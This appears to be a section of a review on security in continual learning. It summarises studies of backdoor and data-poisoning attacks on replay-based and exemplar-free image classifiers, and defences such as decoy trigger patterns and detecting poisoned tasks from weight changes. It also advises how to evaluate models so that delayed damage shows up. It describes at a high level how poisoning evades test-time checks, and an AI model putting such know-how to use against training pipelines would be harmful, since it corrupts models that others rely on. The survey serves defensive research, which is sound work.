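### What test-time defences leave open

A defence can pass every check above and still fail against an attacker who tampers with the training data or the buffer. *Adversarial Targeted Forgetting in Regularization and Generative Based Continual Learning Models* (2021) reports that altering 1% of the training data, in ways people can't see, was enough for a backdoor attack to work against both weight-penalty methods and generative replay.

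*Adversary Aware Continual Learning* (2024) presents a defence against such backdoors. During training, the network learns a random visible pattern as a decoy, which is meant to overpower the attacker's hidden one. The defence doesn't have to find the altered images or know which class the attacker is targeting. It made several replay methods more robust to backdoors on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but it may not stop other kinds of tampering.

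Stored examples are a target even for an attacker with little access. Perla, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Are Exemplar-Based Class Incremental Learning Models Victim of Black-Box Poison Attacks?*, studied an attacker who has neither the network's weights nor any of its training data. The poisoning still did substantial damage. In their supplement, they report that plain replay lost accuracy from the early tasks on, while iCaRL resisted at first and degraded later. A test that stopped after two or three stages could have missed iCaRL's weakness.

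In *Catastrophic Learning*, Kluss and Bunzel (2026) found that tampering with the data in one stage can hinder the network's learning in that stage or a later one. The effects varied widely between methods, and accuracy even rose in some cases. Kluss and Bunzel didn't vary the task order, so some of the variation may come from the particular classes.

*Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2026) found in experiments that poisoning a single task could both increase forgetting and impede later training, even though the attacker had no access to the model or to earlier tasks. It also proposes detecting a poisoned task from the change it makes to the network's weights. A preprint from July 2025 had already reported the effect on later training before another group presented what they believe is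 the first study of attacks on future learning.

Finally, *Amnesia* reports that manipulating which stored examples a network replays can lower its final accuracy even if the examples themselves are intact.

To detect such damage, a defender needs trusted test images for every class and should measure accuracy on both new and old tasks. A joint control trained on the same poisoned data may also be damaged, so it needs trusted data too. Even with these checks, a poisoned stage can look normal when it ends, because the harm may appear only when the network fails to learn the next stage.
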